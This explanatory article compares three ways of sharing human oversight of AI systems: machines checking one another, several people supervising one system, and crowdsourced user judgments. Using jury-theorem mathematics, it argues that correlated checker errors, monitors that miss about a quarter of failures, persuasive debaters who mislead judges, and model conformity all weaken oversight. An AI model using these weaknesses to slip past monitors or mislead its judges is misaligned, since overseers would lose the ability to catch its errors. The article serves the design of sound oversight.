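# Sharing the oversight of AI systems among several machines, several people or many users

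## Three ways to share the oversight of AI systems

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring it during use and stepping in to reduce harm. In the simplest case, one person watches one machine. For example, a radiologist reads the scans that a diagnostic program has marked, or a programmer approves each command before a coding agent runs it. Organisations can also share the work. Several AI systems can check one another while a person supervises the group, several people can supervise the same AI system, or many users can judge a system's outputs and the operator can pool their judgments.

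One overseer per system suits a program that gives one answer at a time, such as a risk score. An AI agent, which carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, is much harder to oversee. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a user can meaningfully review them. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. SiliconANGLE's *It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) puts the load at millions of decisions per second across fields such as fraud detection and trading. This figure comes from an opinion piece, not a measurement, but even a tiny fraction of it would be far too many decisions for people to review one at a time.

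Single overseers also make mistakes. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Long use of automation can make this worse, because people who seldom do a task themselves lose the skill they need to judge it. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as it does more of the work. The older research on automation is firmer than the evidence on AI agents, which is still thin and consists partly of developers' own accounts of their work.

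Users notice faults that staff do not. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk on this by Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University. Eslami's studies trace how users find and document harms that formal expert audits often miss, particularly harms to marginalised communities. Eslami also presented WeAudit, a platform where users can audit AI systems together.

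### What counts as human oversight

Eslami spoke at a seminar on human oversight in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Participants from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law developed a common framework, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

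Oversight is "deliberate" only if an organisation gives someone the job and trains that person for it, so a bystander who happens to notice a fault is not an overseer. The definition also allows several people to share the work. An operator may watch single outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers follow the system's behaviour over weeks. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight (a radiologist corrects one patient's report), systemic oversight (a designer notices that the model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it) and compliance oversight (a hospital officer enforces regulations and contracts).

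*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that people assigned to oversee an AI system must meet to be effective, taken from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers must know enough about the system and about the consequences of stepping in. They must have the power to change what the system does. They must be in control of themselves, which fatigue or a threat can prevent. And they must intend to do the job properly.

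### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human overseers by what happens when they do nothing. A person is a gate if no decision can take effect without that person's contribution, and a switch if the system decides by default and the person can prevent, change or override the decision. A gate is usually called a "human in the loop" and a switch a "human on the loop", though many writers use these phrases loosely.

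An older scale of automation puts approval and veto at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On the scale, this is one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind. The practical consequences support their view, because if the overseer is away from the desk, the computer carries out none of its suggestions at level 5 and all of them at level 6.

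An overseer can use a switch at different times. They may set limits in advance, or watch live and stop a decision before it takes effect. They may also read the logs later, but this can improve only future decisions. All of these can occur in one car. A driver who must confirm each lane change acts as a gate for lane changes. The same driver acts as a live switch for the route, which the car picks unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

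Baum and Laux also claim that only a switch provides oversight in the proper sense. Someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is a necessary part of the process but provides no oversight. Their scheme allows for a careful approver who does prevent harm, since one person can hold both roles. But they see this combination as a problem, because a person who has to keep the process running may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or building the system so that it shows where the operator's judgment differs from independent benchmarks.

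Approval also takes time. Singh and Szajnfarber, in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, simulated troops choosing a route across a minefield. When the AI worked alone, the crossing took 76 minutes on average and the troops hit at least one mine in 20% of runs. When a person spent five minutes reviewing the AI's confidence levels and sent doubtful stretches back for further analysis, the average rose to 102 minutes and the troops hit no mines. The human experts in this simulation avoided every mine when they worked alone, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when approvers are tired or wrong.

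### The swarm, console and crowdsourced arrangements

The three ways of sharing oversight differ in who checks, what the checkers see, when they act and what they can stop.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they see | When they act | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | Several AI systems check one another's work, and one or more people supervise the group | The machines see every output or action; the people see mainly the cases that the machines pass on | The machines act at each step; the people act when a case reaches them | The machines can hold an action; the people can overrule them or halt the group |
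| Console | Several people supervise the same AI system | A live display, a queue of cases or a set of logs | Live, or at a periodic review | A single output or the whole system, depending on their authority |
| Crowdsourced | Many users or paid raters judge outputs, and the operator pools their judgments | The outputs they receive themselves, or a sample from the operator | Usually after the output has appeared | Nothing directly; their pooled judgments change later training or alert staff |

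The swarm arrangement saves human attention through escalation, in which a machine passes a case to a person for a decision. In their report on the Dagstuhl seminar, Langer and colleagues describe a related design for self-driving cars that the participants discussed. One remote overseer is responsible for a fleet in a defined area but does not watch it continuously. The cars make split-second decisions themselves and report critical situations to the overseer, who can change a route, call a task force or put a car into a safe state. Such a design depends on fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once. Each car reports only on itself, whereas in a full swarm arrangement one machine also judges the work of another.

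More can also go wrong when there are more machines. Mitchell and colleagues mention failures in which one agent does not pass on information that another needs. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time human oversight of systems with many agents may not be feasible. Under their definition, the checking machines are technology that supports oversight, and the arrangement counts as human oversight only if a person still monitors the group and can intervene.

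For the console arrangement, Langer and colleagues give the example of a control room whose staff follow conversations between patients and a therapy chatbot and can step in. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied a slower version in a university course, where eight tutors oversaw one AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used over three months. Each tutor read anonymised conversation logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors could not stop a bad answer, since the student had already read it, and the course team used their feedback only once to update the assistant. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. Having several overseers can also blur who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between the two official overseers of a hiring system when they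 mapped its oversight. The EU's AI Act nonetheless requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

Companies already use the crowdsourced arrangement when they build chatbots. OpenAI has people score its models' answers and uses the scores in training, as Axios reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025). Users of a finished product contribute ratings, complaints and reports. Most of these users are not overseers under the Dagstuhl definition, because nobody has given them the task or the power to intervene. Ditz and colleagues distinguish users from oversight staff for this reason, and treat user reports as a signal to the staff, so complaints that no one reads provide no oversight.

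None of the three names is standard. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that academia, government and industry use even the common terms inconsistently. They distinguish 11 ways of combining people and AI, far more than policy usually discusses. "Swarm" is the name most likely to mislead. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) gives the robotics definition, a group of machines that organise themselves through local interactions. Such a group often has a single operator. In *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023), for instance, five drones divide up a search for casualties, and one user looks at their camera images and calls off wasted journeys. The robotics sense is still current, and in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) operators approve a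 robot group's plans. Robots in such a group share a job and need not check one another's work.

### Misses, false alarms and automation bias

Suppose a retailer's AI agents decide 1,000 refund claims a day and get 20 of them wrong, paying some claims they should refuse and refusing some they should pay. A checker, which may be a person or another machine, reviews every decision. The checker catches 80% of the wrong decisions but also flags 5% of the correct ones.

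| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Right decision | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Each day, the retailer's checker lets through 4 bad decisions (misses) and flags 49 good ones as bad (false alarms). Good decisions are so much more common than bad ones that three out of four flags are mistaken, even though the checker handles about 95% of all claims correctly. The checker is still useful, because only about 0.4% of the decisions it passes are wrong, compared with 2% of all decisions. But 65 claims need a second look, and if the checker is a gate, all 1,000 customers also wait until it has finished.

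*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses misses and false alarms with signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates a checker's sensitivity, meaning how well it can tell wrong decisions from right ones, from its response bias, meaning how readily it reports an error on given evidence. Greater sensitivity can reduce both misses and false alarms, but a change in response bias reduces one only by increasing the other. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the evidence for right and wrong decisions follows two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, if the retailer told the same checker to flag less readily and got only 10 false alarms a day, the checker would catch about 11 wrong decisions instead of 16. If it flagged more readily and raised 98 false alarms,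 it would catch about 18.

Human checkers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or on the absence of one, without enough checking. A clerk who sees the agent's verdict before reading the claim is more likely to agree with it, and a clerk whose software raises no warning may assume the claim is in order. In both cases the likely result is a miss. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list causes that include tiredness, workload, poor training, the complexity of the task and how the screen presents information. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Article 14 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, although many of the causes, such as workload, lie with the organisation that uses the system. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a mere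 notice would satisfy this duty. They also warn that people who have learned to distrust the machine may overrule it when it is right, which for the retailer would mean fewer misses but more false alarms.

In a swarm arrangement, further AI agents would check the 1,000 decisions and pass the doubtful ones to a clerk. In a console arrangement, several clerks would supervise the agents together. In a crowdsourced arrangement, customers would report decisions they thought were wrong. They have good reason to report a wrongful refusal but little reason to report a wrongful payment. Whenever more than one checker judges the same claim, the retailer needs an aggregation rule to turn their judgments into one decision. The retailer could hold a refund decision if any checker objects, or only if most do. The first rule leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. How much the extra checkers help under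 either rule depends on whether they make mistakes on the same claims.

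## Why several checkers help only if their errors differ

The mathematical case for using several checkers goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published his jury theorem. It applies to votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, so it covers refund claims but not matters of preference. Condorcet assumed that every voter is right with the same probability p, that p is greater than one half, and that voters err independently, meaning that one voter's mistake gives no information about whether another is mistaken. Under these assumptions, a majority vote among three people is right more often than a single voter, a vote among five is right more often still, and accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

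For an odd number of voters n, Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give the probability that the majority is right as

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Take three checkers who are each right 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five checkers the figure is 94.2%, and with fifteen it is 99.6%.

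The theorem reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If p is 40%, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%, and the figure falls towards zero as the group grows. In 1989, Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that the same holds for voters of unequal skill if p is their average accuracy. The average is a poor guide for small groups, however. In one of their examples, three voters are right 80% of the time and two are always wrong. Their average accuracy is 48%, but the majority is right 51.2% of the time, because it is right whenever the three better voters all are.

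A checker with a good overall record can still be wrong more than half the time on a particular kind of case. The retailer's checker handles about 95% of all claims correctly, but it might catch only 40% of the wrong payments that rest on a forged receipt. A majority vote of three such checkers would catch fewer of those payments than one checker would.

Unequal skill can also make a larger group worse. If a checker who is right 90% of the time shares the decision with two who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. An organisation that knows how reliable its checkers are can avoid this by giving more weight to the votes of the more reliable ones.

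More checkers may also mean less time for each. Arrhenius and Markström model a fixed amount of working time in which a voter starts at 50% accuracy and improves steadily with study. Suppose half an hour with a case brings one reviewer to 80%. Three reviewers with ten minutes each reach 60%, and their majority is right in 64.8% of cases. In this model, the three are more accurate than the single reviewer only if working as a group makes them learn more than twice as fast as they would alone. Real learning is rarely so steady, but the example shows the risk of splitting one careful review into several hurried ones.

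### Any flag, majority or unanimity

Each of the retailer's checkers catches 80% of the wrong decisions and passes 95% of the right ones, so its accuracy depends on whether the decision was right. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe the standard model for such raters, which gives each rater a separate accuracy for each true answer. The calculation therefore has to be done twice, once for the 20 wrong decisions a day and once for the 980 right ones.

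Suppose three independent checkers review every decision, and a single flag is enough to block it. A wrong decision gets through only if all three miss it, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. That makes 0.16 misses a day, or roughly one a week. But a right decision gets through only if none of the three flags it, which has probability 0.95³ = 0.857. The other 14.3% of right decisions are blocked, causing about 140 false alarms a day.

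If at least two of the three checkers must flag a decision to block it, they catch 89.6% of the wrong decisions, or about 18 a day, and block 0.725% of the right ones, which gives about 7 false alarms a day. If all three must flag it, they catch 51.2% of the wrong decisions, or about 10 a day, with one false alarm about every eight days.

| Rule for blocking a decision | Misses per day | False alarms per day | Share of blocked decisions that are wrong |
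|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Any of three flags it | 0.16 | 140 | 12% |
| At least two of three flag it | 2.1 | 7 | 72% |
| All three flag it | 9.8 | 0.12 | 99% |

The majority rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker does. Changing a single checker's response bias could not reduce both. The any-flag and all-agree rules each reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

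The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the majority rule to the any-flag rule prevents 1.9 misses a day but causes 133 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does at least about 70 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is unlikely for an ordinary refund, but plausible for a command that could erase a company's customer records. Moving from the majority rule to the all-agree rule is worthwhile only if a miss does at least slightly less harm than a false alarm. The rule also determines how many blocked decisions any human reviewer would have to check, about 160 a day under the any-flag rule and 25 under the majority rule.

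### What shared errors do to each rule

All of these figures assume that the checkers err independently. Suppose instead that on 30% of the wrong decisions the three checkers always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, as before. On the other 70% they still err independently. Each checker, tested alone, would score the same as before.

Under the any-flag rule, the checkers share one answer on 6 of the 20 wrong decisions and miss a fifth of these, or 1.2 a day. They miss only 0.8% of the other 14, or 0.11 a day. The total is about 1.3 misses a day, eight times as many as if their errors were independent. Nearly all the misses come from the decisions with a shared answer, where adding checkers of the same kind would not help. Even a hundred checkers would leave 1.2 misses a day.

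If the checkers also give the same answer on 30% of the right decisions, the false alarms change too.

| Rule for blocking a decision | Misses, independent | Misses, 30% shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three flags it | 0.16 | 1.3 | 140 | 113 |
| At least two of three flag it | 2.1 | 2.7 | 7 | 20 |
| All three flag it | 9.8 | 8.0 | 0.12 | 15 |

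Shared answers weaken each rule most where it is strongest. The any-flag rule loses much of its protection against misses, and the all-agree rule no longer avoids almost all false alarms. The majority rule still produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single checker, but its advantage is smaller.

Keeping checkers apart doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts, methods or working conditions. Three clerks in separate rooms will all approve the same bad refund if they rely on the same forged receipt. Statisticians call such errors correlated, meaning they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would.

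Correlated errors also make agreement less informative. If three independent checkers are each right 80% of the time on every kind of case, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. If they always give the same answer on 30% of cases and answer independently on the rest, a unanimous verdict is right only 90% of the time. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) simulated panels of AI advisers with correlated votes. These panels split less often than independent ones, and correlation can make them unanimously wrong more often.

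Disagreement is normal in a good panel, though a supervisor who sees the votes might mistake it for a fault. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61%. There is more reason to suspect a panel that splits much less often than its members' accuracy implies, although easy questions or differences in skill can also explain a lack of dissent.

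### The effective number of votes

A common way to express this loss is to ask how many independent checkers would be worth as much as the correlated ones. For n checkers whose errors have an average correlation of r between pairs, the answer is

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always err together. Fifteen checkers with r = 0.4 are equivalent to 15 / 6.6, or about 2.3, independent ones. Adding more checkers cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 2.5 in this case.

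Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly found that dependent sources of numerical estimates are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often remarkably low.

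The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of cases to another. If one vote has variance v, the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. The average of n correlated votes has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes.

The number of votes a panel is worth does not measure its accuracy, and two panels worth a similar number can perform quite differently. The 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled product data, were worth about 2.6 votes and together did better than any one of them. Kohli's nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and their majority vote did no better than the best single judge.

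Part of the reason is that the average correlation leaves open how the errors cluster. Take three checkers, each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. Their errors could follow either of two patterns:

- In 8.8% of cases all three are wrong, and otherwise at most one is. The majority is right in 91.2% of cases, which is better than three independent checkers would manage.
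- In 26.4% of cases exactly two are wrong, and all three are never wrong together. The majority is right in only 73.6% of cases, which is worse than one checker alone.

The formula gives both panels 1.9 effective votes. Under the any-flag rule their order reverses, because the second panel never misses a wrong decision and the first misses 8.8% of them. Kaniovski (2008) developed a method for calculating such upper and lower limits on a jury's accuracy. He also found a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on accuracy, and others in which enlarging a positively correlated jury lowers its accuracy up to a certain size and raises it beyond that. An organisation choosing an aggregation rule should therefore measure how often its checkers all fail together as well as their average correlation.

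Some theorists instead model dependence with an opinion leader whose vote each member copies with some probability. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this model into covariance and correlation, so results from one approach carry over to the other. In the simplest case, where everyone is equally accurate and each member independently copies the leader half the time, the correlation between any two members is 0.25. By the formula above, such a group is never worth more than four independent votes.

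### What remains of the theorem

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a version of the theorem survives some correlation. In the form that Arrhenius and Markström give, the probability that the majority is right is at least

d² / (d² + σ²)

where d is the amount by which the expected number of right votes exceeds half the group, and σ² is the variance of the number of right votes. Positive correlation increases σ² and so weakens the guarantee. For fifteen independent checkers who are each right 80% of the time, the guarantee is 89%, well below their true accuracy of 99.6%. With r = 0.4 it drops to 56%, and no number of further checkers can raise it above about 58%. The true accuracy may be much higher, because the guarantee has to cover every pattern of errors with that average correlation.

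The guarantee approaches 100% only if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this result to questions with many possible answers and to other voting rules. Its condition can hold for people in a sparsely connected social network, because most pairs have little influence on each other. It is much harder to meet when all the checkers depend on the same source, because each new checker is as correlated with the others as they are with each other.

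A majority vote is more accurate when the checkers' errors are negatively correlated, so that one checker tends to be right where another is wrong. Suppose three checkers are each wrong on a different third of the cases. Each is right only 67% of the time, but two of the three are right on every case, so the majority is never wrong. Three independent checkers of the same skill would reach the right majority in 74% of cases. An organisation can rarely arrange its checkers so neatly, but the example shows why a mediocre checker with unusual blind spots may be more useful than a good one that repeats the others' mistakes.

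Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two main assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Voters are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences more than one of them, such as shared evidence. But that evidence will sometimes be misleading, and then most voters are more likely to be wrong than right. In one of their examples, a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a false negative. Asking more doctors to read the same result makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

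*Independent Opinions?* (2012) proves a theorem that allows for such cases. Voters are right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, where the evidence misleads them. As the group grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the share of problems that are easy. Suppose 87.5% of the retailer's wrong decisions are easy to spot, and each checker catches 90% of them. The rest involve forged receipts, and each checker catches only 10% of those. One checker still catches 80% overall. A majority of three catches 85.4% and a majority of five 86.9%, compared with 89.6% and 94.2% if the checkers' errors were fully independent. No majority of any size would catch more than 87.5%, so the retailer would miss at least 2.5 wrong decisions a day on average.

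Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, sum up their revised version of the Condorcet jury theorem as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Whether large groups are better depends on the balance between easy and hard cases. If checkers are right 95% of the time on 70% of cases and 40% of the time on the rest, one checker is right 78.5% of the time, but the accuracy of a very large majority falls to 70%. The large group gains a little accuracy on the easy cases but gets the hard cases wrong, including those a single checker would sometimes have got right.

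Adding more votes cannot raise the limit in these models because it comes from the evidence, but better evidence can. If the retailer's checkers could compare each receipt with the shop's sales records, many of the forged-receipt claims would become easy to judge, and even a single checker would catch more of them.

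## Machines that check one another

Besides returning simple verdicts, as in the calculations above, language models can give reasons, read one another's answers and revise their own. The designer of a swarm arrangement therefore has to decide what each checker sees and how much of its work reaches the supervisor. Six designs are common.

| Design | What the checker sees | What it returns | What reaches the supervisor |
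|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | The task, but nobody else's answer | Its own answer | The most common answer, perhaps with the count |
| Single judge | The task and another model's output | A score, a verdict or a choice between two outputs | The judgment, or only the rejected outputs |
| Panel of judges | The same as a single judge | Several separate judgments | The combined judgment, perhaps with the split |
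| Critique and revision | The task and a draft | Written comments, which the first model uses to revise | The revised draft |
| Debate before a judge | The debaters see the output and each other's arguments; the judge sees the arguments | The debaters argue opposite sides; the judge gives a verdict | The verdict, perhaps with the transcript |
| Monitor | An agent's actions, live or in a log | A warning, or an order to hold the action | A report on the actions that raised a warning |

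### Votes, judges and panels

In an independent vote, several models answer the same question without communicating, or one model answers it several times with some randomness, and a program picks the most common answer. Researchers call the one-model version self-consistency. When Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026). Newer models leave less room for improvement. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested 23 small models that already solved 87.9% of their GSM8K problems alone, and a vote over nine answers raised this to 91.0%.

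A program can count votes only if it can detect when two answers are the same, which is easy for a refund decision and hard for a written report. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), each model instead reads a numbered list of finished answers and returns only the number of the one it selects. The supervisor then sees which answer won and how many votes it received, but not why the models chose it.

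An AI judge suits open-ended work because it can assess an output without having to produce one. But it may be too lenient. *AI-Supervisor* (Long, 2026) cites an evaluation of machine-written research papers in which automated reviewers gave 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave 3.8.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different developers, to cut costs and reduce a judge's bias towards output from its own family of models. Ferreira and colleagues used a panel to check biographies written by other models. Three judges compared each factual claim with a reference article and labelled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. No judge came from the same generation of models as any that wrote the biographies, and the researchers listed the claims on which the judges disagreed so that someone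 could settle them.

A panel does not always beat its best member, however, as Kohli's nine judges showed.

### Critique, debate before a judge, and monitors

When a draft improves after a critique, the comments may have helped, or the model may only have needed a second attempt. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the two effects. Five agents answered 4,900 questions, and their majority vote was right on 76.2%. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent then either reconsidered alone or read the others' reasoning first. The agents' individual accuracy on these questions rose from 37% to 42% when they reconsidered alone and to 46% when they read the others' reasoning. But the majority vote across all the questions ended at 77.35% either way, and exchanging reasoning used 57% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes).

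Debate before a judge is meant for cases where the judge knows less than the models it oversees. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses it to find errors in a model's response. Two debaters take opposite sides on whether the response contains an error. Each writes an argument for the judge and private reasoning that the judge does not see. The debaters are instructed to adopt valid points from the other side.

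The best-known experiments on this design date from 2024 and used models that are now well out of date. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, report Khan and colleagues' finding that non-expert judges became more accurate after hearing expert debaters, and more so when the debaters were optimised to persuade. Ferreira and colleagues note that this line of work, including a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, shows the clearest gains when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. But persuasive debaters can also mislead, and Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which a judge model often preferred a confident, emotional falsehood to a calmly stated truth.

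A monitor checks an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs or the payments it makes, as well as the final result. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had a model read the logs of agent teams and label the failures. Its labels were 94% accurate when compared with those of human experts, but as with the retailer's checker, the high overall accuracy is misleading. The model found only 77% of the failures the experts had marked, so a supervisor who read only its reports would have missed nearly a quarter of them.

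### Debate compared with a plain vote

Many researchers use "debate" for a design that has no judge. The models answer separately, read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds and then vote. Du and colleagues introduced this version in 2023 and reported that it beat a single model. Some or all of that gain could have come from the voting, so later studies also compared debate with a vote among models that had not seen one another's answers.

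Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. Ferreira and colleagues compared three agents that debated for three rounds with a vote among nine separate answers, so that both methods used the same number of answers.

| Experiment | One model | Plain vote | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% (best version) |
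| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% (best version) |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 small models | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

On average, debate beat a single model in all three comparisons but never beat the plain vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote's lead came from mathematics. The vote got 99% of the arithmetic problems right, while the best version of debate got 76% and fell to 67% when it ran for five rounds. On the five sets of questions outside mathematics, the same version of debate was about one point ahead of the vote.

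Choi and colleagues explain why discussion may make agents more alike without making them more accurate on average. In their model, an agent holds some units of belief in each answer and adds one for every agent that gives that answer. Suppose each of five agents starts with 3 units on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. On average, three of the five give the right answer and two the wrong one. Each agent then has 6 units against 4, which is still 60%. If four agents happen to be right, everyone's belief in the right answer rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%, but over many questions the rises and falls cancel out. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

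In the model, agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. An agent that could recognise a good argument would do better. When Choi and colleagues forced every agent to keep a correct answer once it had found one, the accuracy of a five-round debate rose from 71% to 83%. No real system can do this, because it requires having the correct answer in advance.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, mainly because every agent rereads the others' answers in each round. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Teams that mixed different models did slightly worse when they debated (88.4%) than when the same models voted separately (89.4%). In some runs, the transcript had silently exceeded the amount of text a model could read at once. This made debate appear 1.8 points worse than voting, but the two were level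 once the researchers corrected the problem. Other studies may have underrated debate for the same reason.

Some debates beat a vote. The method in *Remember and Reweight* (2026) gives agents a memory of past cases and puts more weight on confident answers. It outscored a vote with the same number of model calls on all three models tested. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that models with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) generally did better by discussing until they agreed, while models with 8 billion did better by voting. Most of the evidence for voting comes from small models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models deliberately because the strongest ones answer nearly all of these test questions correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. For now, a plain vote is the better default when a program can count the answers, but there is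 little evidence about how the best current models would debate harder questions.

### How discussion spreads mistakes

Debate can also make a group of models less accurate. Wynn and colleagues put three small models from 2023 and 2024 into ten groupings and compared the accuracy of the majority vote before and after discussion. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groupings, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it fell in seven, once by 12 points. On GSM8K, it rose in six and fell in four.

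One cause is conformity. Hussain and Nielbo measured it in 23 models that anyone can download and run. They asked each model a question, then asked it again after telling it that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to that wrong one on MMLU, GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

| What the model heard | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
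|---|---|---|---|
| One model gives the wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most give the wrong answer, one gives the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four agree on the wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four agree and say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four agree and give a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The size of the majority mattered more than how confident it sounded. Claims of certainty made the wrong answer less persuasive, while a short reason made it slightly more persuasive. Some of the dropped answers were lucky guesses. But among the answers that a model had kept against one opponent, four opponents still overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

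Telling a model to stand firm can also make it resist valid corrections. The strongest earlier remedy that Hussain and Nielbo tested, a prompt called Reflection, made models keep 7.9 points more of their correct MMLU answers, but also made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when the other models were right. For a checker, the second effect matters as much as the first. Asking the model to reason through the question before committing to an answer improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where it could work the answer out. Hussain and Nielbo therefore suggest that, where possible, an agent should derive its own answer before it sees anyone else's.

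Smaller models seem to follow the majority most closely. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model faced seven others, and the number of allies giving the right answer varied. Models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed to the wrong answer 27.8% of the time with no allies and 25.2% with two, but only 3.5% with four, when the wrong answer was outnumbered. Models with 27 billion or more conformed 7.1% of the time with no allies, and less with each ally added. Hussain and Nielbo found no link between size and conformity, though all their models had at least 14 billion parameters in total.

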